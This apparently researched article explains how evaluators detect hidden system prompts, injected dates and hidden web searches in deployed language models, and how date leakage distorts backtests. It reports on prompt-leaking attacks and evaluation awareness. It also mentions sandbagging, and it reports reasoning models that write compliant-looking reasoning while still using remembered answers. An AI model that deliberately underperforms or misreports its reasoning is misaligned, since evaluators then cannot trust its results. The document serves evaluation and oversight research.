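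Prompts hardly affect the estimate. Telling a model that it was a different year changed its verb tenses to match only 1.7% of the time, so a hidden date line should have little effect. But the evaluator needs the probabilities of the next words, which chat apps don't show. With an error of 10 months, the estimate is also too imprecise to show whether the weights contain a particular event. When the researchers added months to the prompt to get a finer estimate, the result for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was January 2029, five years after its training data ended.

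### Release dates and safety margins

A developer has to finish training a model before releasing its weights, so weights that haven't changed since their release can't contain information about later events. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues call the release date a strict upper bound. Unlike a test score, the release date doesn't depend on how the model answers.

For an open-weight model, anyone can keep a copy of the files and confirm that they haven't changed. With an API, outsiders have to trust the provider that a model name still refers to the same weights, so Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date a less reliable bound on the model's knowledge there. Even with open weights, an evaluator has to look up the release date of the exact version. Their table lists DeepSeek-R1-0528 as released on January 22, 2025, but that date is for the original R1. The digits in the name refer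 to an update of May 28, so the listed date is four months too early to serve as a bound.

A model's release date limits what its weights can contain, but not what later prompt updates can add, such as the notice about the June 2026 suspension in Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt. The release date therefore helps identify leaks. If a model's output includes an unpredictable fact from after its release, and its weights haven't changed, the fact must have come from the scaffolding.

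It is harder to tell where a model got a fact that dates from between its stated cutoff and its release. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, because a model's real cutoff may be that much later. This helps, but no fixed buffer is safe for every model. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the pretraining data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025 and its post-training data ends in May 2026. An evaluator who knew only the September date and added three months would still be five months short.

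The size of the buffer also depends on which date the developer publishes. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, half a year apart, and researchers sometimes use the earlier kind, the date for reliable knowledge. For example, *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check whether citations are genuine, lists reliable-knowledge dates for the Claude models.

A buffer may be pointless for the newest models. Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24, 2026, less than two months after its stated cutoff, so a three-month buffer would last until the end of August. An evaluator might as well start from the release date. Either choice leaves only a few months of events to ask about.

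## How can one detect hidden instructions or a hidden search?

A model can only get facts about events after its release from text in its input, and the evaluator wrote only part of that text. The simplest tests for hidden text need a few questions and answers. Others need the provider's token counts, hundreds of sampled responses, or the probabilities that the model gave to each word.

### Asking for the date

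The easiest test is to switch off all tools, leave the system prompt empty and ask for today's date. The evaluator then asks again with an unrelated system prompt. Willison found GPT-5's hidden date this way.

One correct date could be a lucky guess, so the evaluator should repeat the question on several days. If no date reaches the model, its input is identical every day, and it names any particular date with the same probability every day. The probabilities of n different dates can't add up to more than 1, and their product is largest when each is 1/n. Therefore

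P(right on n different days) ≤ (1/n)ⁿ

The chance of guessing the date correctly on all five days is at most 1 in 3,125, even for a model whose guesses happen to be concentrated on exactly those five dates. Five correct answers are therefore very strong evidence that the date comes from outside the model's weights.

Detecting a hidden date doesn't reveal who supplied it. The provider, a reseller, or a software library on the evaluator's own computer could have added it. At 6 p.m. in San Francisco it is already the next day in UTC, so if a model gives an evaluator there tomorrow's date, the date probably didn't come from the evaluator's clock. Sending the request without a library rules out the library as the source.

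A model may have hidden instructions even if it answers that it can't know the date. The sentence OpenAI added for GPT-4o mini contained a cutoff but no date, so asking for the date would not have revealed it. A wrong date can be informative if it never changes. For example, a Llama model that answers July 26, 2024 every day is probably getting that date from the default in its chat template. In the Claude app, a correct date reveals almost nothing new, because Anthropic's published prompt already includes a placeholder for it.

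A similar question can expose a hidden search. With search supposedly off, the evaluator asks for something too recent and too minor to be in any system prompt, such as the score of a lower-division football match played yesterday. Correct answers on several days mean that some software is fetching text. The evaluator could also publish a web page with a harmless invented detail, wait for search engines to list it, and ask about that detail. Wrong answers prove less in either test, because an app with search doesn't use it for every question.

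### Counting the tokens

Hidden text takes up tokens, and APIs report how many input tokens each request used. If the provider counts everything, the total should be

reported tokens = f + |h| + |s| + |q|

where |h|, |s| and |q| are the lengths of the hidden text, the developer's system prompt and the question, and f is the number of tokens that mark where messages begin and end. For an open-weight model, anyone can read f off the chat template. A surplus that stays the same whatever the question is then a sign of hidden text.

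Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, tried this on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models hosted by many companies. They sent four short messages, three times each, to the 75 endpoints (models offered there) for which they could calculate the expected count. On the two most realistic messages, 44% of endpoints reported a count that differed from the official template's, but many of these counts were too low or varied from call to call. Only nine endpoints had the same surplus every time.

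Most of the nine surpluses are too small to be much of a prompt. Five endpoints had one extra token each, which is more likely to be a stray formatting marker than an instruction. The other four had 6, 7, 12 and 25. The 25 extra tokens were on a Llama 3.2 model and may come from the template's two date lines, which Wang and colleagues left out of their expected count because a provider may reasonably omit them. By a rough count, those lines and the markers around them come to about 25 tokens. If so, the method found a date that Meta documents openly, though it would still matter in a backtest.

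For a closed model, f is unknown, so a small surplus is hard to recognize. The evaluator can still send the same request every week and watch for a jump in the count, which would mean the provider had changed the input or the way it counts.

A token count with no surplus is evidence against hidden instructions only if the provider counts the text it adds. OpenAI evidently didn't for GPT-4o mini in 2024. It now offers a separate counting service that returns "the exact count the model will receive", including formatting tokens. Taken literally, this covers hidden instructions, but the service's description doesn't mention them.

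In May 2026, Anthropic's *Token counting* called the count an estimate that might include tokens Anthropic adds automatically and doesn't bill for. A December 2026 version no longer has that note. In its example, the system prompt "You are a scientist" and the message "Hello, Claude" come to 14 tokens. If that count is complete, nothing as long as the suspension notice was added. A request with a weather tool comes to 403 tokens, far more than the tool's short description could account for, probably because Anthropic adds a system prompt for tools. In 2024, Anthropic's *Tool use pricing and tokens* listed that prompt as 395 tokens long for Claude 3 Opus and said customers paid for it.

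Search results are much longer than a date, so a hidden search through the API should add hundreds or thousands of tokens, again assuming that the provider counts them. Anthropic's counting service rejects requests that include web search, but each response comes with a record of the tokens used. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, explains that the total is the sum of ordinary input, text written to the cache and text read from it. An evaluator who looks only at ordinary input could miss a long hidden prompt that the provider had cached. Chat apps don't normally display any of these figures.

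### Asking the model about its prompt

A model can often describe its instructions because they are part of the text it reads, but it can also invent a plausible prompt, just as it can invent a plausible citation.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) got more than 80% of 1,200 applications to reveal their system prompts. They checked the recovered text with the developer when possible. Otherwise, they repeated the query ten times and accepted the text only if at least seven answers agreed in content and two researchers independently judged it a leak.

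Asking a model for its system prompt repeatedly exposes an invented prompt only if the model makes up a different one each time. Models can also be consistently wrong about themselves, as their answers about their own training cutoffs show. Asking in different words, in new sessions and from different accounts makes an invented prompt less likely to pass the check by accident.

Agreement on an arbitrary detail is better evidence. For example, Willison asked GPT-5 about "oververbosity" without stating its value, and the answer still matched the extracted prompt. Willison also found similar wording on GitHub that had leaked from ChatGPT before. This makes it more likely that OpenAI writes such prompts, but it also means that GPT-5 could have learned the wording from the web in training.

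A match with a published prompt is therefore the strongest evidence of hidden instructions when the prompt is newer than the model's training data. A model might have memorized a famous leaked prompt from before its cutoff, but if Claude Opus 4.6 names Claude Fable 5.2 on the day Fable 5.2 launches, the name can't have come from training data.

An evaluator can also measure how well a particular model reports its instructions by writing a system prompt with a dozen arbitrary rules, asking the model to describe its instructions, and counting how many rules it gets right and how many it invents. If the model does well, its reports about text the evaluator can't see deserve more trust, though it may be trained to guard the provider's instructions more closely than the developer's. A model's denial that it has instructions is very weak evidence, because it may have been told to hide them. Yang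 and colleagues found that about 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had told the model to protect those prompts.

### Comparing samples of responses

Some tests avoid asking a model about its prompt and look for differences in what it writes. The evaluator sends the same questions through two access paths many times and compares the two collections of responses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

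MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two responses from the first path, b and b′ are two from the second, and E means the average over many pairs. In the version that *AgentProv* and other studies use, k counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If two responses from the same path match in 12 positions on average, and two from different paths match in 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Identical paths should give about 0.

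To decide whether 6 is large, the evaluator shuffles all the responses into two random groups hundreds of times, recalculating the statistic each time. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the paths probably differ.

Researchers developed these tests to catch companies that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. A hidden prompt interferes with the tests because it changes the responses even when the weights are the same. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the responses of five small open-weight models with and without added system prompts.

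| Text added | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 models flagged | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Every flag in the table is a false alarm for someone trying to identify the model, but a correct detection for someone looking for hidden text. Model Equality Testing caught 10 of 15 additions, which is useful, but a hidden prompt that changes the output too little could still go undetected. The test never flagged Hammer2.1, one of the models, even with the longest prompt.

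The rank-based test requires more from the evaluator. According to *DiFR* (2025), it typically compares one response from the API with 100 from a copy of the model that the evaluator runs, and it needs that copy's probabilities for each token. Wang and colleagues propose AgentProv, which offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to send an email, and records which one it picks. The method ignores the wording of responses. A full test takes 1,000 requests and costs well under a dollar at typical prices. It distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models, and small changes to the prompt rarely affected it.

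Using both kinds of test can narrow the cause. If the wording differs between two paths but the choice of tools doesn't, the paths may well use the same weights with different surrounding text. This pattern isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues found it on four of the five OpenRouter endpoints they tested that had surplus tokens, but also on two of the four that had none. They couldn't check what the companies were actually running.

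Different serving software could also explain a difference in responses. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that responses from the same model could differ considerably even when a reputable company hosted it. They also found that Model Equality Testing had little power to detect smaller models with compressed weights, often flagging them about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. An evaluator should therefore compare each path with itself first, then add a known prompt to one side of the comparison to measure how much it changes the responses.

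Another approach is to compare what the models know. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify a model by its repeatable answers, including wrong ones, to questions near the edge of its knowledge. In tests, their method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. The method could establish that an app and an API serve the same model before anyone attributes a difference between them to scaffolding. But a hidden search could correct some of the wrong answers used to identify the model, so a mismatch might mean either a different model or the same model with search.

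A chat app's responses may differ from the bare API's because the app has a system prompt, so comparing the app with an API request that includes the published prompt is more useful. Any remaining difference suggests unpublished text, although different settings, such as the amount of randomness in each response, could also explain it.

### Testing for a particular prompt

An evaluator who suspects a specific sentence can calculate how well a response fits with that sentence present. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, start from the average log-probability of the response r, given the candidate prompt p and the question q:

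M(r) = (1/n) Σ log P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens in the response. They calculate M in advance for many responses that the model wrote with p and many that it wrote without p, and fit a distribution to each group. For a new response, they take the ratio of the two densities:

Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

Suppose M averages −0.5 for responses written with the prompt and −0.9 for those written without it, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. A response with M = −0.6 gives Λ ≈ 55, so it is about 55 times as probable with the prompt as without it.

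The question has to be one whose answer the prompt would affect. If the candidate is "Today is November 9, 2026", a question about how old someone is could work, but a question about prime numbers would give a ratio near 1 whether or not the sentence was there. A high ratio supports the candidate or something close to it in meaning, but not its exact wording. The model might still have read some other hidden text if the ratio is low, since a low ratio is evidence against only that candidate.

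Jiang and colleagues built PromptKeeper, a defence in which the provider, who knows the prompt, checks each response before sending it and replaces any that would reveal too much. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the similarity between attackers' results and the real prompt from 91.0 to 73.1 out of 100, almost the same as when there was no prompt to find (73.2). This is encouraging for responses that repeat much of a prompt, but it doesn't show how often an outsider would correctly detect a single hidden date.

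The main obstacle is limited access to token probabilities. Jiang and colleagues used open models because closed APIs return too few probabilities. OpenAI's API, for example, returned them only for the five most likely tokens at each position, and only for responses the model had just written. When another company hosts an open-weight model, the evaluator can score the hosted model's responses with their own copy of it.

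### One question under four conditions

One can combine the simplest of these ideas to find out where a particular fact came from. The design below gives predicted answers, not results from a reported experiment.

The model is Claude Opus 5, whose stated cutoff is the end of May 2026. One question is whether Anthropic suspended access to any of its models in June 2026 and, if so, on what dates. Anthropic's published prompt covers this. The control question is who played in the July 2026 football World Cup final and what the score was. The prompt doesn't mention the match, and the finalists and score together are hard to guess.

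The evaluator asks both questions under four conditions: through the API with nothing added, through the API with the published prompt and the date filled in, in the chat app with search off, and in the chat app with search on. Each conversation is new, with memory off. Asking each question 20 times under each condition takes 160 conversations. If the model never answers a question correctly in 20 tries under one condition, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate for that question and condition is below about 14%.

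| Where the fact is available | Bare API | API with published prompt | Chat, search off | Chat, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Published prompt, not weights | Doesn't know | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Search only | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Correct if it searches |

If Anthropic's documentation is accurate and complete, answers about the suspension should match the second row, and answers about the football final should match the third. These results would be good evidence that the information about the suspension comes from the prompt and the information about the final comes from search.

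Even then, the last column doesn't show how the model learned of the suspension, because the notice and a web search both contain the answer. A correct answer about the football final shows only that search works. The evaluator could ask for a detail that is in Anthropic's public statement about the suspension but not in the notice. If the model gives that detail with search on but not with search off, it probably looked it up.

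Other results would be harder to interpret. If Claude gives the dates of the suspension through the bare API but not the football result, a late stage of training may have covered June, or Anthropic may add the notice to API requests without documenting it. If Claude gives no information about the suspension, its weights may still contain it, since Claude may have learned to be cautious about events after its cutoff.

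If the app gives the correct football result with search off, there are at least three possible explanations: an unpublished version of the prompt, late training data, or a search that the setting didn't stop. If the model gives the dates through the API with the published prompt but the app doesn't, the app is probably using a different version of the prompt.

As a control, the evaluator can ask about a later event, such as the result of a match played in August. If Anthropic hasn't changed the weights since releasing Opus 5 on July 24, they can't contain that result. If the bare API also gets it right, something is supplying current text. The evaluator can then check whether the token count exceeds the length of the submitted prompt by enough to account for a search result.

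## Can an evaluator make a model act as if it were another date?

Many tests need a date other than the real one. A simulated year in business needs a calendar, and a backtest set in 2021 needs a model that reasons only from what people knew in 2021. The obvious method is to write the date in the prompt. That may be enough for a simulation, where the model only has to act as if the date were real. In a backtest, the model must also avoid using anything it learned about later years.

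### A simulation set in August 2026

In September 2025, Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, ran a simulation in which GPT-5-mini managed a small business. The company set the simulation's date to August 10, 2026, but OpenAI's API was also giving the model the real date. In the reasoning that Andon Labs published in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, GPT-5-mini wrote that the simulation's date conflicted with its "system date of September 17, 2025". It wrote that it could go ahead but should ask the user whether to simulate from the later date.

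GPT-5-mini later wrote that the simulation "seems simplified" because suppliers would accept bank details by email and then deliver. It also mentioned the fee that "the simulation will automatically deduct".

Andon Labs blames the date for all of this. That is plausible, but the post doesn't include a run in which the two dates agreed, and a business this simple might have looked artificial to the model anyway.

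One reader asked why Andon Labs didn't just replace the fictional date with today's. The company had considered this, but it then couldn't have reproduced the test when it ran newer models later. Sales might depend on the season, for example, so a model tested in August would face different problems from one tested in February. An evaluator could get around this by rerunning an older model on the same day as each new one, but would then have to pay for two runs per comparison.

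Starting the simulation on the real date would also help only briefly. The hidden date follows the real date while the simulated calendar moves on, so the two differ from the second simulated day unless each simulated day lasts a real day.

Another reader pointed out that newer models might know about events after the fictional date. The company replied that it picks a date in the future. This works for a while, but the date it chose, August 10, 2026, was almost eleven months away at the time and has now passed. Evaluators eventually have to replace any such date, and the new results won't be strictly comparable with the old ones.

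### Is there an override?

Andon Labs wanted an API setting that would replace the date. Someone who appears to work at OpenAI replied that the company would take "a serious look" at this. The main worry was that dozens of small options would make the API confusing. Later the same person wrote that the setting wouldn't come soon, although the API team knew about the request and was mostly in favor.

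There is still no sign of such a setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide advises developers to add a date only if their application needs a different reference point, such as the user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. It describes adding a second date but doesn't mention removing the first. OpenAI's list of new features in GPT-6 doesn't include a date setting either.

In August 2026 another developer was still asking for a documented override. The forum post *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* describes a test of GPT-5.6 Luna at 10:39 p.m. on August 13 in Bogotá, when it was already August 14 in UTC. The developer put the local date in the system message and asked the model what day it was, and it answered correctly. The developer then attached OpenAI's web search tool and asked again. The model didn't search, but it answered August 14.

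With the search tool attached, the number of input tokens rose from 61 to 4,497. When the developer asked whether the context contained any other statement about the date, the model quoted a sentence that the developer had not written, which gave the date as August 14. The developer tried marking the local date as authoritative, repeating it after the user's message and giving the search tool the user's time zone, but none of these changed the answer. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the cause in the thread, but the jump in tokens is strong evidence that attaching the tool adds a lot of text.

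In a backtest, a date instruction that works without tools may therefore stop working when the evaluator attaches OpenAI's search. The evaluator can probably avoid this by supplying their own search tool, which a backtest usually needs anyway to limit what the model can find.

With an open-weight model, the evaluator can set the date directly instead of asking the model to override it. OpenAI's gpt-oss format, for example, puts the date in a system message that the evaluator can write. The evaluator can choose any day and move it forward with the simulated calendar, so the model never receives two dates.

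### Does it matter if a model notices?

In some tests, a conflict between dates directly affects the score, because a scheduling agent that uses the wrong date will propose the wrong appointment. The developer of one such agent objects in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* that the conflict makes it impossible to judge how well a model will do the real task, since the result also depends on how the model resolves contradictory dates.

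Andon Labs has a different worry. It says there is evidence that models behave differently when they know they are in a simulation, and mentions sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Its excerpts show that GPT-5-mini noticed the conflict, but not that it behaved differently as a result. Andon Labs doesn't report in the post whether the model then earned less money or took different risks.

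Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, offers some indirect evidence. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activations between the two cases to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

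In every model, at least one layer separated test questions from ordinary users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a random test question scores as more test-like than a random ordinary message, so 0.5 is chance. This result is moderate, and choosing the best of many layers inflates it.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model rated 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer strategically), and at least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0. The internal score also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction.

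Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activations of four models toward "evaluation" while the models generated text. This made the models more likely to write that they were being tested. The average rating rose by up to about 0.7 points for the smaller Olmo 3 model and 0.2 for the larger one.

These results are a reason not to rely on what a model says. If GPT-5-mini had written nothing about the date, Andon Labs couldn't have concluded that it had accepted the simulation. But the experiment by Heidari and colleagues didn't involve dates. It changed what models said about being tested, and the researchers don't report whether it changed how well the models did the task.

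Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

An evaluator could test Andon Labs' claim directly with an open-weight model. They could run the same simulation many times with the hidden date matching the calendar, and as many times with a conflicting date, then compare the profits. The weights and the task would be identical, so a consistent difference would be due to the conflict.

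Even perfect control of the date might not make a simulation convincing. According to one reply to Andon Labs, a deployed model normally has internet access and can use it to find out the date, so a model with no access, or with a strangely limited version of the internet, could infer that it is probably still in testing. An evaluator in 2025 can't imitate the internet of 2026, because nobody knows what will be on it. The argument is good for agents that normally browse the web but weaker for other uses. Many ordinary products built on an API give the model no web access, so a lack of access there is little evidence of a test.

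### Questions that reveal their own answers

In a backtest, a model that knows the real date can sometimes deduce an answer from the fact that the question has already been settled. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Their example is a question someone might have asked in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" The Queen was born in April 1926, so a yes could not be settled before April 2026. If an evaluator uses the question in 2025 and the model knows that it has been settled, the model can infer that the answer is no.

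The deduction requires no knowledge of the Queen's death in 2022. A model trained only on text from before 2021 could make it, provided that it knew the real date and knew that the evaluator had chosen questions with known answers. In symbols, the model should replace its forecast P(yes) with

P(yes | settled by 2025) = P(yes and settled by 2025) / P(settled by 2025)

and the numerator is zero. A hidden date supplies half of what the model needs. The form of the test often supplies the other half, because evaluators rarely ask a model to forecast "as of 2021" unless they can already score the reply.

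A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be settled early only if the answer is yes. It could have been in a dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, which contains questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024. A forecaster who knew those dates could then infer the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had been settled early and so required no forecasting. In another dataset, whose questions had all been settled by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew that date.

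Those shares are lower bounds on how many questions have the flaw. Paleka and colleagues didn't measure how often models exploit it. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.20 exploited the flaw every time, its score would improve to about 0.18 on a dataset where 10% of questions are affected, and by less than 0.01 on one where 3.8% are. Even the larger gain is modest, but it could change the ranking of agents with similar scores.

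Questions written after the fact can also give subtler clues to their answers. Some researchers generate "past" questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. For example, a question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this unless a body had been found or a program had altered a real report to create a similar question with the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues judge that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific to have been asked in advance, though they admit that this is subjective. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

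News reports also leave gaps. If a company closes in early 2025, a forecaster in 2024 could have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But a program that writes questions from late-2025 news is unlikely to produce that question, because few people are still writing about the company.

An evaluator could in principle prevent the deduction about the Queen by making the model act as if it were 2021, but it is easier to choose different questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could by now have confirmed any possible answer. Under this rule, the question about the Queen was unsuitable in 2025 but became acceptable after April 2026, when she would have turned 100. The rule prevents this kind of leak whatever the model treats as the current date, but it leaves fewer questions.

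### Telling a model to forget

Choosing better questions doesn't help if the model learned the answers in training, so an evaluator might tell it to use only what was known before a certain date. If models could do this, evaluators could use decades of past events for backtests.

The instruction works fairly well for simple questions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B an artificial cutoff and three kinds of question:

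- Some asked for a fact that had since changed, such as who the US president is, with a cutoff in 2022. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time.
- Others asked for the meaning of a word that had changed. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70%, but an answer counted as a success if it merely moved closer to the older meaning.
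- The hardest asked about the consequences of an event after the cutoff. A model with a cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them until 2021. The success rate was about 19.2%.

The first kind of question doesn't really require forgetting. A model trained on the dates of Joe Biden's presidency can name him as president for 2022 even if its training data also covers his successor. The third kind is closer to a forecast. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that the pandemic is one of the things to ignore.

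The three models date from 2024, so these averages are out of date. Gao and colleagues also tested two reasoning models from early 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On the questions about consequences, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% to 20.1% of the time. Taken alone, these results suggest that newer models might solve the problem.

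### Leakage depends on the task

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also tested models from 2024, so its leakage rates describe older models, but they show how much leakage depends on the task. In two of the four tasks, the researchers first checked that a model could recall an answer when asked normally, since it can't leak what it can't recall. They then asked again with an earlier date. The table gives the leakage rate with only the date in the prompt, then with an added instruction not to use later information.

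| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price a year ahead | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Date an event one week ahead | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Date an event one year ahead | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
| List facts about a topic | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| List notable research papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

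The instruction helped a great deal with share prices but didn't help with research papers. Liu and colleagues suggest that models give less weight to a paper's date than to its content. Asking a model to check its answer for later information and redo it if necessary usually worked best. This cut Claude's rate for events a week ahead to 2.7%, but it didn't help with the lists of facts.

A low rate of leakage doesn't always mean a good simulation of the past. In the share price task, a prediction counted as leaked if it came within 3% of the true price, so a model could avoid leakage by giving a price that was far off. With the instruction, GPT-4o stopped repeating the real price, but it didn't forecast like someone in 2022 either. Its predictions were on average $491 away from those of human analysts, compared with $72 without the instruction.

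The questions about events also send a mixed message. One asked for the exact date on which the cruise ship Costa Concordia "ran aground off Italy, causing 32 deaths". Someone living before the accident couldn't answer, but the wording states that it has already happened, and the model may reasonably take this as a request for history. (The date the model was given in this printed example, January 28, 2012, is in fact two weeks after the accident, so a correct answer there wouldn't be leakage at all.)

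### Does the instruction work for forecasts?

The most relevant test for backtests uses real forecasting questions and somewhat newer models. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model told to ignore what it knows (simulated ignorance) with a model that doesn't know (true ignorance). They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The answers to 201 were known before any of the models' stated cutoffs, and the other 276 only after all of them. To simulate ignorance, they told the models to use nothing from after January 1, 2023.

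If the instruction worked perfectly, a model should do equally well on both sets. Li and colleagues therefore measured the gap

gap = mean Brier score on later questions − mean Brier score on earlier questions

and the share of it that the instruction removed

share closed = 1 − (gap with instruction) / (gap without instruction)

Across the nine models, the instruction closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% in business, leaving a gap of 0.010, and 33% in politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. The researchers suggest that heavily covered events such as elections leave a stronger trace in a model's weights. The differences between fields are rough, however, because six fields of similar size would each have only about 33 of the earlier questions.

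The later questions might simply have been harder, but Li and colleagues have good evidence against this. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, counting only forecasts from each question's first two weeks. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (The paper labels these as scores with the instruction, but the gap is nearly twice as large as the ones it reports elsewhere for that condition, so they probably come from models without it.)

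DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, probably because it had learned the answers in training. Its training data covered most of that quarter, while GPT-5.1 had a cutoff of September 2024. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers were in neither model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23.

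Reading a model's reasoning would not have exposed most of this. When Li and colleagues had the models reason step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of the written reasoning did not explicitly refer to later information, yet the gap remained. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. It gave a probability of 100% and cited ratification by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which happened only after the cutoff it was supposed to observe.

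The three reasoning models had larger gaps than the other six (0.097 versus 0.067 when all of them reasoned step by step). This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were much better at ignoring later events. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, but their tasks differed, which may explain the conflicting results. The question about the Tokyo Olympics offers two answers, and a model can infer that someone in 2018 would have said 2020. A forecasting question has no such fixed answer, so the model has to estimate how likely an outcome would have seemed, and it is hard to keep that estimate independent of what happened.

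Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning has taught reasoning models to write arguments that look compliant but still lead to the remembered answer. A simpler possibility is that these three models remember more, since the group of six includes some much smaller ones, such as the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss.

Even if the gap closed completely, the model might not be simulating ignorance. A model that remembers every outcome could hedge by giving 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't. Its Brier score would be 0.49², or about 0.24, the same as the models' average on questions they couldn't know about, even though its forecasts would favor the correct outcome every time. The 91% in business could reflect extra caution as well as less use of remembered answers.

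Li and colleagues recommend against backtests on events from before a model's cutoff. Their results support this for the models they tested, the newest of which is from late 2025. A newer model might do better, but anyone relying on an instruction to act as if it were an earlier date should first repeat the comparison with questions the model can't know about. If there are enough of those questions for a proper comparison, the evaluator may as well use them for the backtest itself.

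### What about facts in the prompt?

Gao, Liu, Li and their colleagues all tested knowledge in the weights. None of them put a later fact in a system prompt and told the model to ignore it, so an evaluator can't use their rates to predict what Claude would do if asked to disregard the notice about the June 2026 suspension.

The tests with conflicting dates concern text in the prompt, and the models differed in which date they used. But these tests only require a model to choose between two dates, not to reason as if it had never read one of them.

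A fact in the prompt could be easier for a model to ignore than one in its weights, since the evaluator can point to the exact sentence. It could also be harder, because chat models learn to rely heavily on the text in their context, and a provider's instructions may take priority over the evaluator's.

An experiment on this would have a cleaner control than Li and colleagues could use, because an evaluator can remove a fact from a prompt. They had to compare different questions, since nobody can temporarily remove a fact from a model's weights. An evaluator could use the API to ask Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights shouldn't contain the suspension, to forecast as of May 2026 whether export controls would force an AI company to suspend a model that year. The model would answer many times with the notice in the prompt and an instruction to ignore it, and many times with the same instruction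 but no notice. If the forecasts matched, the instruction would have worked for that fact.

In an ordinary API test, the evaluator can leave the notice out. The experiment would matter most for tests in the chat app, where the evaluator can't delete Anthropic's prompt and can only ask the model to disregard it.

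## Do API results describe the chatbot that people use?

An API test keeps a chat app's news notices and product lists out of the model's input, but it also leaves out everything else the app adds, such as rules about tone, safety filters and memory. Most evaluators use APIs, even though most people use these models in an app. Several teams asked the same questions through both in 2025 and 2026, and all of them found differences, though not always in the same direction.

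### Nine benchmarks, two access paths

The largest comparison is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Wang and colleagues tested seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in the Claude app, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking settings. They compared each with the closest model they could find on the provider's API.

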